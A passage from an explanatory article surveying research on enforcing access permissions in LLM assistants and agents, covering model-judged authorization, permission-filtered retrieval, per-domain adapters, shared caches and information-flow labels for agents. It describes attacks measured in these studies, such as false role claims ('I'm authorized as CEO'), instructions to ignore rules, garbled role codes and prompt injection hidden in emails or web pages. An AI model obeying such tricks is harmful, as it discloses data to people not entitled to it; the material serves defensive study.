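| Refusals when the role was garbled | 48.8% | 31.5% |

These systems were 90% accurate but granted between a fifth and a quarter of the forbidden requests. Models that wrote full answers were generally less accurate.

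Garbled roles perhaps show the clearest difference from ordinary access control. When the researchers changed role codes such as "1.2" to "01.02", the best systems let at least half of the requests through. An RBAC system would find no role called "01.02" and deny access. The models handled roles from outside the company almost perfectly, so they seem to have learned what a plausible role looks like instead of checking each role against a list.

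Users can also lie about their role. When requests began with phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this", a small Llama model resisted 70% of the time, and 87% after training on such tricks. Changing the roles is also laborious. An RBAC administrator adds a role by editing a list, but these models learned their roles in training, and the researchers didn't test adding new ones afterwards.

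### ARBITER and 10,000 requests

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) leaves the access decision to the model in a retrieval-augmented system like Copilot. The documents were 603 descriptions of spells from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, and the roles were types of character. For example, a wizard may learn about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds, which belongs to clerics and paladins.

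ARBITER uses a model to judge the request before the search and the answer after it. The prompt for the first check tells the model to work out which roles could plausibly ask such a question and check whether the user's role is among them. Another program tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer. The test set has 389 questions, of which the system should block 261 and answer 128.

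The best version, which used Qwen2.5-14B, made the right decision 85% of the time. Without a filter, the four models tested were right 42% to 46% of the time. A conventional filter, which compared the user's role with a list attached to each spell, reached 91% with Qwen2.5-14B.

The conventional filter made mistakes partly because the search missed relevant documents, and partly because the model had learned about the game in training and answered from that. Keeping a document out of a model's input doesn't protect the contents if the model has already learned them. This should be less of a problem with a company's private files, which a public model is unlikely to have been trained on.

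An error rate of 15% means 1,500 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests, but only if two thirds of the requests are forbidden, as in the test. Most people at work presumably ask for things they may have. The published precision and recall imply that ARBITER wrongly disclosed about 9% of what it should have blocked and wrongly refused about 28% of what it should have answered. For the conventional filter, the figures are about 2% and 25%. Per 10,000 requests, that gives roughly:

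| Forbidden requests | System | Wrongful disclosures | Wrongful refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67%, as in the test | ARBITER | 600 | 910 |
| 67%, as in the test | Conventional filter | 130 | 810 |
| 5% | ARBITER | 45 | 2,630 |
| 5% | Conventional filter | 10 | 2,350 |

The 5% is an assumption for illustration. The estimate also assumes that both error rates would be the same for office documents as for spells, and that nobody repeats a request. The last assumption favors ARBITER. If every rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 9% chance of success, someone who tried five versions would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so the 38% is only a rough guide.

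When few requests are forbidden, wrongful refusals are by far the more common mistake. If the system refuses one in four legitimate questions, staff will probably stop using it or ask for an exemption.

### Writing out the permission check

More recent work tries to make the check part of how the model produces an answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, put permission labels on the user, the retrieved documents and the available tools. They then fine-tuned models to write down which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has and whether they match, before giving an answer or a refusal. The rule is:

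answer ⇔ the user's labels include every label on the question, the documents and the tools

This resembles the category condition in the Bell-LaPadula model, except that the language model applies the condition itself. The researchers tested this approach on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with questions the models could answer from memory, questions about supplied documents, and commands for a phone.

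On average, the models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests. Attackers who held the wrong permission and used persuasion or other tricks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time on questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was weaker against users with no permission, and failed in 6.5% of cases without any trick and in 9.1% with the most effective one.

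For authorised users, Mistral was about ten percentage points less accurate on general knowledge questions than it was with ordinary fine-tuning, but no less accurate on phone commands.

The written check seems to control the answer. When the researchers inserted a false statement that a permission didn't match, Qwen3-1.7B went from never refusing to always refusing. The opposite case, in which an attacker gets the model to write that an unauthorised user has permission, matters more for security.

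### Adjusting the model's internal state

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal calculations instead of its written reasoning. A model represents text internally as lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers compared these states with and without a statement of the user's permissions, and found that permissions shifted them mostly in a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of 4,096 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation.

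PERMIT learns these directions, and a small adjustment for each permission level, without retraining the rest of the model. If h is the hidden state, R the projection onto the learned directions and fₖ the adjustment for permission level k, the new state is:

h′ = h + α Rᵀ(fₖ(Rh) − Rh)

The number α sets how strongly the model suppresses restricted information. If α is too low, restricted information leaks, and if it is too high, the model also suppresses information the user is allowed to see.

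The test used medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents, with four permission levels for each type of user. The model always had the whole text and had to reveal only the permitted fields. The first two columns of figures show how often it disclosed something restricted:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% | – |
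| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 14.0% |
| PERMIT, best version | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The attacks were instructions to ignore the rules or claims that the user was an administrator. On Llama, PERMIT kept almost as much of the permitted content as putting the rules in the prompt did, and on Qwen it kept much more. These results are good, but they come from one dataset. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT alongside existing access control.

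### What a file permission cannot express

The main attraction of these methods is that they can share part of a file. A file permission gives Owen all of a report or none of it, whereas a model could tell him that the supplier's service will resume on Monday and leave out how the attackers got in. *Contextual Candour* (2026) introduces a test for such partial answers, with four roles from intern to senior executive. Each record has several layers of sensitivity. The model sees them all but should disclose only those that suit the role. Earlier yes-or-no tests can't measure this because they treat access and disclosure as the same thing.

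A model can also decide on access to information that isn't stored in a file. If it learned during training how to make a dangerous chemical, document permissions can't keep it from using that knowledge, but Chain-of-Authorization can train it to work out which permission a question needs.

Restrictions are harder to enforce when a user can infer restricted data from permitted data. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who may see hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries. Both columns pass the access check, and multiplying them reveals roughly what the salary column would have shown. A model could in principle notice this and refuse. But Fei and Yang exclude such cases from their benchmark, and Klisura and colleagues define the right decision by the columns a query uses, so their experiments don't show whether models do this reliably. They mainly test models on decisions that ordinary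 software can make exactly, and provide little evidence about the judgements for which a company might need a model.

A model's judgement can still be useful before an exact check. In a simulation with 2,000 requests, Klisura and colleagues compared an agent that kept rewriting rejected queries with one that considered the permissions first. The second agent needed 2,734 model calls instead of 5,168 and responded in 0.5 seconds on average instead of 4.4. If the database also enforces the permissions, it rejects any query the model wrongly approves, but a user whose request the model wrongly refuses gets no answer because the database never receives the query.

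### Results on newer models

The error rates above come from old models, so they don't show how often the best current models make errors. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 and the version of DeepSeek-R1 in these tests date from early 2025 or before, and most of them are small. The 2026 papers on Chain-of-Authorization and PERMIT also used models from that period. The researchers had reasons to choose these models, since fine-tuning and changing hidden states require access to a model's internals, and Lorenzo and colleagues wanted models that a company could run on its own computers.

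*IH-Benchmark* (2026), from July, has results for newer ones. It tests whether a model keeps to its higher-priority instructions when others conflict with them, which is related to obeying an access policy but doesn't involve roles as such. Three of its categories are relevant here, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Disclosure control | Capability authorization | Parameter authorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
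| GPT 5.4 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 95.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.3 | 81.1 | 97.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 68.5 | 94.2 | 98.3 |

These scores suggest that newer models would do considerably better than GPT-4o-mini on the role experiments too, though the tests are too different to say by how much. Grok 4.20 was among the best at parameter authorization but far behind the others in the table at disclosure control, so a good score on one kind of permission is weak evidence about another. The models in the table are no longer the latest, and the role experiments described here give no error rates for models from late 2026.

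## Keeping restricted data away from the model: retrieval filters and separate adapters

In most of the experiments above, the model had the restricted data and had to decide whether to reveal it. Software can instead keep the data away from the model when the user isn't entitled to it. An organisation's data reaches a model either through a search step that adds documents to the model's input, as in Copilot, or through fine-tuning on the documents, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A filter on the search step keeps restricted documents out of the input. Protecting data in the weights takes more work, because the organisation has to train separate sets of weights on separate data and load only the sets the user is entitled to.

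### From document to answer

Retrieval systems usually search fragments of documents, often about a paragraph long, so the access check has to work on fragments too. A typical system goes through five steps:

1. It splits each document into fragments, copies the document's permissions onto every fragment, and converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, it looks up her roles.
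3. It builds a filter that describes the fragments those roles may read.
4. It searches for the permitted fragments whose vectors are closest to the question's vector.
5. It gives the best matches to the model, which writes the answer.

The roles have to come from the login, since a user could write anything in the prompt. The filter is necessary because search ranks text by relevance, which has nothing to do with permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state the combined condition, for a question q, a user u and a fragment d:

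d may reach the model ⇔ relevance(q, d) > θ and policy(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the minimum relevance. Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested the condition on 300 invented documents from finance, engineering and legal departments. They sent 300 questions in which a user in one department asked about another department's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of the questions retrieved at least one forbidden fragment, and with it none did. They also tried 90 prompts with tricks such as false claims about the user's role. Without the filter, 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden text, and with it none did, because the filter uses only the user's identity and the tags on the fragments. The filter added about 19 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for the model itself.

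The questions were designed to find forbidden text, so the unfiltered rates don't show how often staff would see it in ordinary work. The filtered rate is more informative. Unlike the model-run filter that Lorenzo and colleagues built, a tag comparison requires no judgement and fails only if a tag, an identity or the software is wrong.

Chen and Taipalus (2026), in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, measured how filtering retrieval affects the answers. They used 16,412 pairs of medical questions and answers, each tagged with one of 16 types, such as symptoms or treatment. GPT-3.5 classified the user's question, and the system searched only the types that were both relevant and open to the user's role. A wrong classification could therefore send the search to an unhelpful type but not to a forbidden one. On 500 questions, the filter raised the precision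 of the retrieved text from 0.89 to 0.95 and the correctness of the answers from 0.49 to 0.56. Most of this gain probably came from matching the type of question, not from access control.

The paper's demonstration shows a patient receiving information about symptoms, although its policy gives that category to doctors but not patients. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. A filter enforces the permissions in its database even if they differ from the written policy, just as Copilot applies permissions that are too broad.

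### Filtering before or after the search

The five steps above filter before the search (pre-filtering). Many systems instead search everything and then discard the forbidden results (post-filtering). Both methods keep forbidden fragments from the model if they work correctly, but they can give it very different amounts of permitted text.

Suppose Ruth's company has 10,000 fragments and Owen may read 2,000 of them. He asks the assistant what he should know before his meeting with the supplier, and the system is set to retrieve ten fragments. Eight of the ten best matches come from the incident report, which he may not read. The other two, which he may read, rank 4th and 9th. The next eight he may read rank 13th, 18th, 22nd, 27th, 31st, 38th, 44th and 49th.

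| Method | Fragments searched | Results before any discarding | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 10,000 | Ranks 1 to 10 | 10 fragments, 8 of them forbidden |
| Post-filter | 10,000 | Ranks 1 to 10 | 2 permitted fragments |
| Post-filter with a wider search | 10,000 | Ranks 1 to 50 | 10 permitted fragments |
| Pre-filter | 2,000 | The 10 best permitted fragments | The same 10 permitted fragments |

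The simple post-filter finds two of the ten fragments it should, a recall of 20%. Owen gets an incomplete answer, and unless the system tells him, he won't know that there were eight more useful fragments he was allowed to see.

The remedy is to retrieve more results than the model needs, but it is hard to know how many. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, multiply the search by an inflation factor:

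λ = all fragments in the index / fragments in the index that the user may read

They round λ up to a whole number. For Owen, λ is 10,000 / 2,000 = 5, so the system should retrieve 50 results to keep ten. This works in the example because one in five of the nearby results is permitted, the same share as in the whole collection. If he asked about the break-in, nearly all the close matches might be forbidden, and 50 results wouldn't be enough. Another method, which *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) attributes to the database Milvus, doubles the number of results retrieved until enough permitted ones remain. Owen's question would need four searches, for 10, 20, 40 and 80 results.

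Arceo and Narsing measured how recall falls when the filter is applied after the search. Although their system retrieved five times as many results as it needed, recall fell from 1.000 with 100 fragments to 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Recall fell in exact inverse proportion to the size of the collection, which suggests that the artificial test data caused much of the decline. The loss may be smaller in real collections, but it is still a problem, and Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search.

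In its simplest form, pre-filtering compares the question with every permitted fragment, which is quick for 2,000 fragments and slow for 20 million. Large collections therefore use an index that links each fragment to similar ones, so that the search can follow the links towards the best matches and skip most of the collection. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) concludes that pre-filtering is most efficient when few items pass the filter, and post-filtering when most do. Checking permissions at each link also works well when most items pass, but when few do, forbidden items can block the search from reaching permitted ones.

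Newer measurements show the same pattern. *RACORN* (2026) presents an improved hopping index, but when only 0.1% of items were permitted, simple pre-filtering was 6 to 238 times faster than that index on all five test collections. This assumes the system already has a list of the permitted items, which a company could prepare for each role. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) found that when most items passed the filter, post-filtering in one common database was as fast as pre-filtering in another, or slightly faster.

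For security, the earlier check seems better. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, calls late enforcement far riskier than early enforcement. A post-filter receives forbidden results and has to remove all of them, so one forgotten line of code can expose them. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) calculates that if an assistant has 12 tools that each read from 15 tables, programmers have to remember the filter in up to 180 places. An omission produces no error message. The paper recommends putting the rule in the database itself, so that no tool can query the database without it.

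In a simulation in *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), filters in the application leaked another customer's data in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, and a filter in the database leaked none. The simulation deliberately included the filter bugs, so the 0.2% doesn't estimate how often real systems leak.

Even a bug-free post-filter may not isolate data completely. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that the results of permitted searches can indirectly reveal something about the forbidden data, and that physically separate indexes prevent this.

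### The cost of many roles

Separate indexes are also fast, because each search covers only text that the user may read. The cost is storage, since a fragment that five roles may read has to be in five indexes. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, measured this with a million passages from Wikipedia, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. The table gives the storage relative to one shared index:

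| Permission pattern | Average share a user may read | Most roles per user | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company hierarchy | 3.6% | 1 | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random | 5.4% | 3 | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Two levels of job roles | 12.8% | 3 | 7.0× | 134× |
| Two levels, more roles per user | 28.5% | 9 | 7.0× | 408× |

An index for each combination of roles would let someone like Ines, who has two, search a single index, but it can take hundreds of times as much storage. With one index per role, the system searches two indexes for her and merges the results, which was only slightly slower.

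HoneyBee takes a middle course by grouping roles that read many of the same documents. In the company hierarchy, it was up to six times faster than a post-filter on a shared index and needed only 1.4 times the storage. With random permissions, it was only 1.3 times faster and needed 1.9 times the storage. Han and colleagues divide the data more finely, into blocks that exactly the same roles may read, and then copy or merge blocks within a storage budget. Copying takes extra space but keeps forbidden text out of an index. Merging avoids the extra storage, but the filter has to stay because the merged index can contain text that some of its users may not read. Their better version was 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee for users with one role. Both studies used synthetic permissions, so a company with many one-off exceptions might see smaller gains.

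### Permissions that change

Copying permissions onto fragments creates a second record that can become outdated. If Leila loses a role, the system can apply the change to her next question, as long as it looks up her roles each time. But if a document's owner removes a role's access, the system has to update every fragment of that document. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating the permissions and updating the vectors when they were in separate tables, and no gap when the database updated both in one transaction. A gap of 3.54 milliseconds is close to the best case for separate systems. A company that copies permissions once a night could have a gap of a whole day.

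A short delay in enforcing a lost permission matters more when a program does the reading. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates an agent that performs 100 operations per time step and loses its permission at the start. If the system rechecks the permission only after 60 steps, the agent performs 100 × 60 = 6,000 unauthorised operations. If the system checks after every 50 operations, the agent performs 50, regardless of its speed.

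Retrieved text can also stay in the conversation after a user loses access to it. If Leila retrieved part of the incident report at eleven and lost access at noon, the text is still in the model's input at one o'clock unless the system rechecks earlier material at each turn, as Arceo and Narsing recommend. Backups cause a similar problem. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) points out that hiding a fragment from searches doesn't erase it, so a company has to keep the record of the withdrawal for as long as any copy exists. Otherwise, restoring a backup could make the fragment searchable again.

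### Fragments of mixed sensitivity

Fragments are smaller than files, but each has only one set of permissions. If one paragraph of the incident report covers the return of the supplier's service and the attackers' method, Owen gets both facts or neither.

Splitting the text into sentences would help, but Chen and Taipalus found in early trials that single-sentence fragments lost their context and made answers less correct. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, describes newer systems that remove individual names or facts from a fragment and check permissions again just before the text reaches the model. But recognising the sensitive facts requires some of the judgement that the filter had made unnecessary. When many people need only part of a document, it may be simpler to have the author write a separate version for wider circulation.

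### Shared caches

Some systems cache finished answers and reuse them for similar questions, which can bypass even a filter that works perfectly. If the cache ignores who is asking, Owen could receive an answer written for Ruth without any search taking place. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, but *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the system then finds fewer reusable answers and has to run the model more often. A compromise would be to share answers only among people with identical permissions.

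Model servers also keep a lower-level cache of the calculations for text they have already processed. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), servers with several customers look up these calculations by the text alone, regardless of who sent it. A faster response can reveal that somebody else has already submitted the same words, although the cache doesn't return anyone's text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that with separate caches, users waited 2% to 9% longer for the first word from a model with 13 billion weights, and 8% to 39% longer with 70 billion. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends that every component, including the search and the cache, check the identity attached to a request before supplying any data.

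### Why fine-tuning defeats file permissions

A retrieval filter can work because the documents are still separate when the user asks a question. Fine-tuning removes that separation. Suppose Ruth's company trains a model on its incident reports, price lists and personnel files together. Each document slightly changes many of the same weights, and there is no record of which documents changed which weights. The model uses all the weights to answer Owen's question, so it can reveal what an incident report says even though the file store blocks him from opening it.

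Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a model fine-tuned on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users. A company can instruct the model to keep secrets or train it to refuse requests based on the user's role, but the model still decides what to reveal. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue in *Permissioned LLMs* that access control must work every time, so they keep the data separate during training instead.

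### One adapter for each domain

The paper divides an organisation's data into security domains, each a collection of records that require the same credentials, such as all files open to the same group. For each domain, the researchers train an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Every training batch comes from one domain and changes only that domain's adapter.

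When a user sends a question, a system around the model verifies her credentials and looks up her set of domains, S(u). She can't edit this set. The system attaches it to the question, and the model loads the corresponding weights:

W(u) = the combined adapter weights of all domains in S(u)

The researchers call an answer "relevant" to the user's domains if the model produced it using only W(u) and the weights that all users share. They define enforcement as correct if every answer to every user is relevant. This definition depends on which weights the model used, not on what the answer contains, so they can prove that their method satisfies it without examining any answers.

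The slightly older *AdapterSwap* (2024) also chose among adapters according to access rights. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. With Llama 2, perplexity on restricted documents was 2.4 with the right adapter and 15.2 without it. *Permissioned LLMs* adds a formal definition, a way to audit the system, and a comparison of methods for users with access to several domains.

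### A user with two domains

Suppose the company has three domains: Response, Sales and Personnel. Ruth gets the Response adapter and Owen the Sales adapter. Ines is entitled to both domains, and the paper tests three ways to serve her:

| Method | What Ines's question uses | Extra work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activate | Both adapters at once, with their outputs averaged | None | The adapters interfere with each other |
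| Merge | One adapter made by combining the weights of the two | A calculation for each combination | Less interference with many domains, but still some |
| Union | A new adapter trained on the data of both domains | A training run for each combination | Computing cost |

None of them gives Ines anything from Personnel. Union gives the best answers but scales badly, since three domains have only three pairs, while ten have 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations in all. The researchers expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations, which seems right, because most combinations of departments don't match anyone's job. *PermDoRA* (2026), a follow-up, considers averaging the scores of separate adapters instead of merging their weights, but the running time then grows with each domain.

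If Ines leaves sales, the system can switch her to the Response adapter at her next question. Moving a document is much harder. If the company transfers a report from Response to Personnel, the Response adapter and the adapter for Response and Sales have already learned from it, so the company would have to retrain both. With retrieval, it would only have to change the tags on the report's fragments. Retrieval therefore seems the better default for documents whose permissions often change.

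### How the paper measures enforcement

A proof about the method doesn't rule out a programming error, so Jayaraman and colleagues also designed an audit. The auditor logs in as someone with access to Response and asks a question based on that domain's data. She then asks the same question as someone who has access only to Sales. If the adapters are properly separate, the first answer should be clearly better. The utility gap is the difference in quality, averaged over questions and pairs of domains:

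gap = | quality with the right adapter − quality with the wrong adapter |

Another test uses membership inference, a technique for guessing from a model's output whether a text was in its training data. Success normally means a privacy failure, but here it shows that the domains are separate, because the auditor can tell which domain's adapter is active. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

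The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five public datasets, each with three to ten domains. For users with one domain, the membership scores were close to 1.0 on most datasets. The table shows the results for Llama and users with two domains. The gap is in exact-answer accuracy, so 0.59 means 59 percentage points. The membership scores come from the simplest of the paper's five tests.

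| Dataset | Gap: Activate | Gap: Merge | Gap: Union | Membership: Activate | Membership: Merge | Membership: Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| RCV1 (news) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
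| PubMedQA (medical research) | – | – | – | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The gaps for Activate and Merge are small because interference made the right adapter worse, which left less of an advantage to measure. They don't indicate leaks. On PubMedQA, other measures of quality showed almost no gap, because the domains were made by clustering similar articles and all resembled each other. The strongest membership test still scored 0.99 or higher there with all three methods.

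These measures can detect a system that loads the wrong adapter. They would probably miss a smaller mistake, such as including twenty personnel files in the Response training data, because both measures are averages over whole domains and the adapters would still be easy to tell apart. The proof assumes that someone sorted the files correctly, so an auditor would also need to check the training lists. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains or scale well to more than a handful of domains.

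*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that nobody can cleanly separate restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. This objection is strong against dividing up the weights of a model already trained on every domain's data. It applies less to adapters that never received the other domains' data, although the interference between adapters shows that separation still has a drawback.

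### What users can still infer and pass on

Retrieval filters and separate adapters give a similar guarantee. If the login, the tags or domains, and the software are correct, the model can't quote a company document it never received. This is a stronger guarantee than any refusal rate in the previous section, but it doesn't cover what the model learned in its original training or protect against an attacker who has somebody else's credentials. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), which selects adapters with a secret key, acknowledges that the key controls which adapter the model uses but not what that adapter has learned, so a stolen key works until the company replaces it.

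The guarantee also doesn't cover conclusions the model draws from permitted documents. Suppose the filter correctly hides the restructuring plan from Brenda. She is still allowed to read the list of frozen vacancies, the personnel department's room bookings and a notice that the lease on her floor ends in February. If she asks the assistant what is likely to change this year, it could combine the three and tell her that her team is closing, which is what the company wanted to keep from her.

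*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this aggregation inference. Even if a user may read every document the model combines, the system has to determine whether she may have the result. The paper describes this problem as unsolved in general, partly because an agent may discover documents as it works, so nobody knows in advance which ones it will combine. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) finds the same problem when someone combines individually harmless answers from several agents. A company can forbid the combinations it has thought of, as RBAC can forbid two roles in one session, but it can't list every possible combination.

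Neither method stops Ruth, who is entitled to the incident report, from sending Owen a summary of it. *Protection Is Not One Event* makes the general point that a record of zero unauthorised retrievals doesn't show what happens after an authorised one.

Removing the sensitive sentence from the summary may not be enough. If Ruth's assistant still advised Owen to change his passwords and postpone the contract renewal, he could probably guess what the sentence said. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether the recipient of an assistant's message can guess a private fact that the message doesn't state. It compares the results with a control in which the assistant never had the fact, so that lucky guesses don't count as leaks.

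In a shared chat, a system could at least limit the search to fragments that everyone present may read. Bhatt and colleagues argue for taking all participants into account in this way. This limit would keep the incident report out of a channel Owen belongs to.

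## Labels that follow data through an AI agent

A retrieval filter has no further effect once Ruth's assistant has the supplier's report. Information-flow control also covers any summary the assistant might send to Owen. Software labels the report, gives everything derived from it a label at least as strict, and checks that label before the result leaves the system.

The Bell-LaPadula model did something similar for military secrecy levels, and Dorothy Denning gave the idea a general form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, summarize her rule. Every value has a security class, and information may flow from one place to another only if the order of the classes permits it:

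x may flow to y ⇔ label(x) ⊑ label(y)

The symbol ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". In a lattice, any two labels have a least upper bound, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. A text derived from x and y gets this label:

label(new text) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

If the only labels are "public" and "secret", the least upper bound of two labels is the higher one. If a label is a list of permitted readers, removing readers makes it more restrictive, and the least upper bound is the intersection of the lists. A text that draws on two documents may reveal something from either, so its readers need permission for both. An empty list would be just as safe but would needlessly exclude people who may read both documents.

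These labels control confidentiality. Agents also need integrity labels, which record whether an outsider could have influenced a text. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page (a prompt injection), and an agent that reads the page may carry them out with its user's permissions. Anything derived from both a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. If the labels list possible writers, the result's label contains the union of the lists rather than their intersection, because anyone who could write to either source could have influenced the result.

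| | First source | Second source | Text derived from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted readers | Ruth, Ines | Owen, Ines | Ines |
| Possible writers | Ruth, Ines | Owen, Ines | Ruth, Owen, Ines |
| Trust | trusted | untrusted | untrusted |

The first row gives the right answer for the briefing Ines wanted from the incident report and the price list. Copilot's priority rule would have let Owen decrypt the briefing.

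### Alex's unanswered emails

Microsoft's June 2026 article *Information-flow control* works through an example with emails. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered messages in his inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Each email's readers are its sender and recipients, so Priya's has the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}.

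The agent reads both and drafts a reply to Marco. The label of the draft is:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't on the list, so the agent can't send the reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the calculation would be:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The agent could then answer Marco by itself, since he already has everything the reply could contain. The table adds a third case, in which Marco copied Priya on his email instead.

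| | Readers of Priya's email | Readers of Marco's email | Readers of a reply that draws on both | May go to Marco without approval | May go to Priya without approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original case | Alex, Priya | Alex, Marco | Alex | no | no |
| Priya copies Marco in | Alex, Priya, Marco | Alex, Marco | Alex, Marco | yes | no |
| Marco copies Priya in | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya, Marco | Alex, Priya | no | yes |

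The label depends on what the agent has read, not on what it writes. In the original case, even a reply to Marco that said only "I'll get back to you on Friday" would need approval. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, the label would still have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out without approval.

### The check before each tool call

The design behind this example is FIDES, which a group at Microsoft published in May 2025 in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues). It builds on the way agents normally work, in which a program sends the conversation to a model, and the model either answers or requests a tool, such as one that reads a mailbox or posts a message. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Because the model can only request a tool, the program can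 check each request before running the tool.

FIDES uses this loop in three steps:

1. Labelling. Each tool result arrives with an integrity label and a confidentiality label, either for the whole result or for individual fields. The user's request normally starts as trusted and public.
2. Propagation. The program combines the label of each new result with the label of the conversation so far. Whatever the model writes next gets the combined label, since nobody can tell precisely which parts of its input affected the output.
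3. Checking. Before each tool call, a policy engine outside the model compares the labels with the policy for that tool. It can allow the call or block it, and Microsoft's later versions can also ask a person.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first concerns integrity and applies to consequential actions, such as a bank transfer. The second applies to tools that send a text d to recipients R:

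trusted action: the call may proceed ⇔ trusted data alone led to the call and its arguments

permitted flow: the call may proceed ⇔ R ⊆ readers(d)

Alex's example uses the second policy, which limits where the data can go but doesn't by itself stop a prompt injection from steering the agent.

A sharing label's effect depends heavily on how an organisation combines the two policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, lets a tool send data out if either policy is satisfied. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel works the same way. If the context is trusted, it allows the message without looking up who is in the channel. It compares the channel's members with the permitted readers only if the context is untrusted, and if any member isn't on the list, it asks the user. This approach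 is called robust declassification. An attacker can't trigger the wider release, so the designers assume that the user intended it.

This is a sensible defence against outsiders, but it does little to protect the supplier. If Ruth's assistant has read only her request and the incident report, which comes from a trusted store, the sample policy would let it post a summary in a channel that Owen belongs to. Ruth may well have intended that, but the supplier never agreed to it. The model may also have misunderstood her, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make harmful mistakes even when all the data is trusted. To enforce the supplier's label, Ruth's company would have to require the permitted-flow check in every context, a stricter combination that Costa and colleagues also describe.

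### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

An agent often uses tools that run on someone else's server, so programs have to pass the labels to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI programs to such tools, has no agreed format for labels. But its messages have a general metadata field, `_meta`, which Microsoft uses to carry them.

A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks a server to post a sentence in a Teams channel. The request is labeled "untrusted, public", while the sentence has its own label, "trusted", with a list of two permitted readers. The server can also use the field that carries these labels to publish a policy for each tool. Applying a policy may involve looking up further facts, such as the current members of the channel. For labels that restrict sharing, this avoids relying on an outdated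 copy of the list.

Programs that don't know about the labels can ignore the field and work as before. This makes the format easy to adopt, but it also means a label protects nothing until the receiving program checks it. MISP's TLP tags have the same weakness.

Most of the system was still experimental when Microsoft described it:

| Part | State in June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| GitHub's MCP server | Adds labels to its results if the user switches the feature on |
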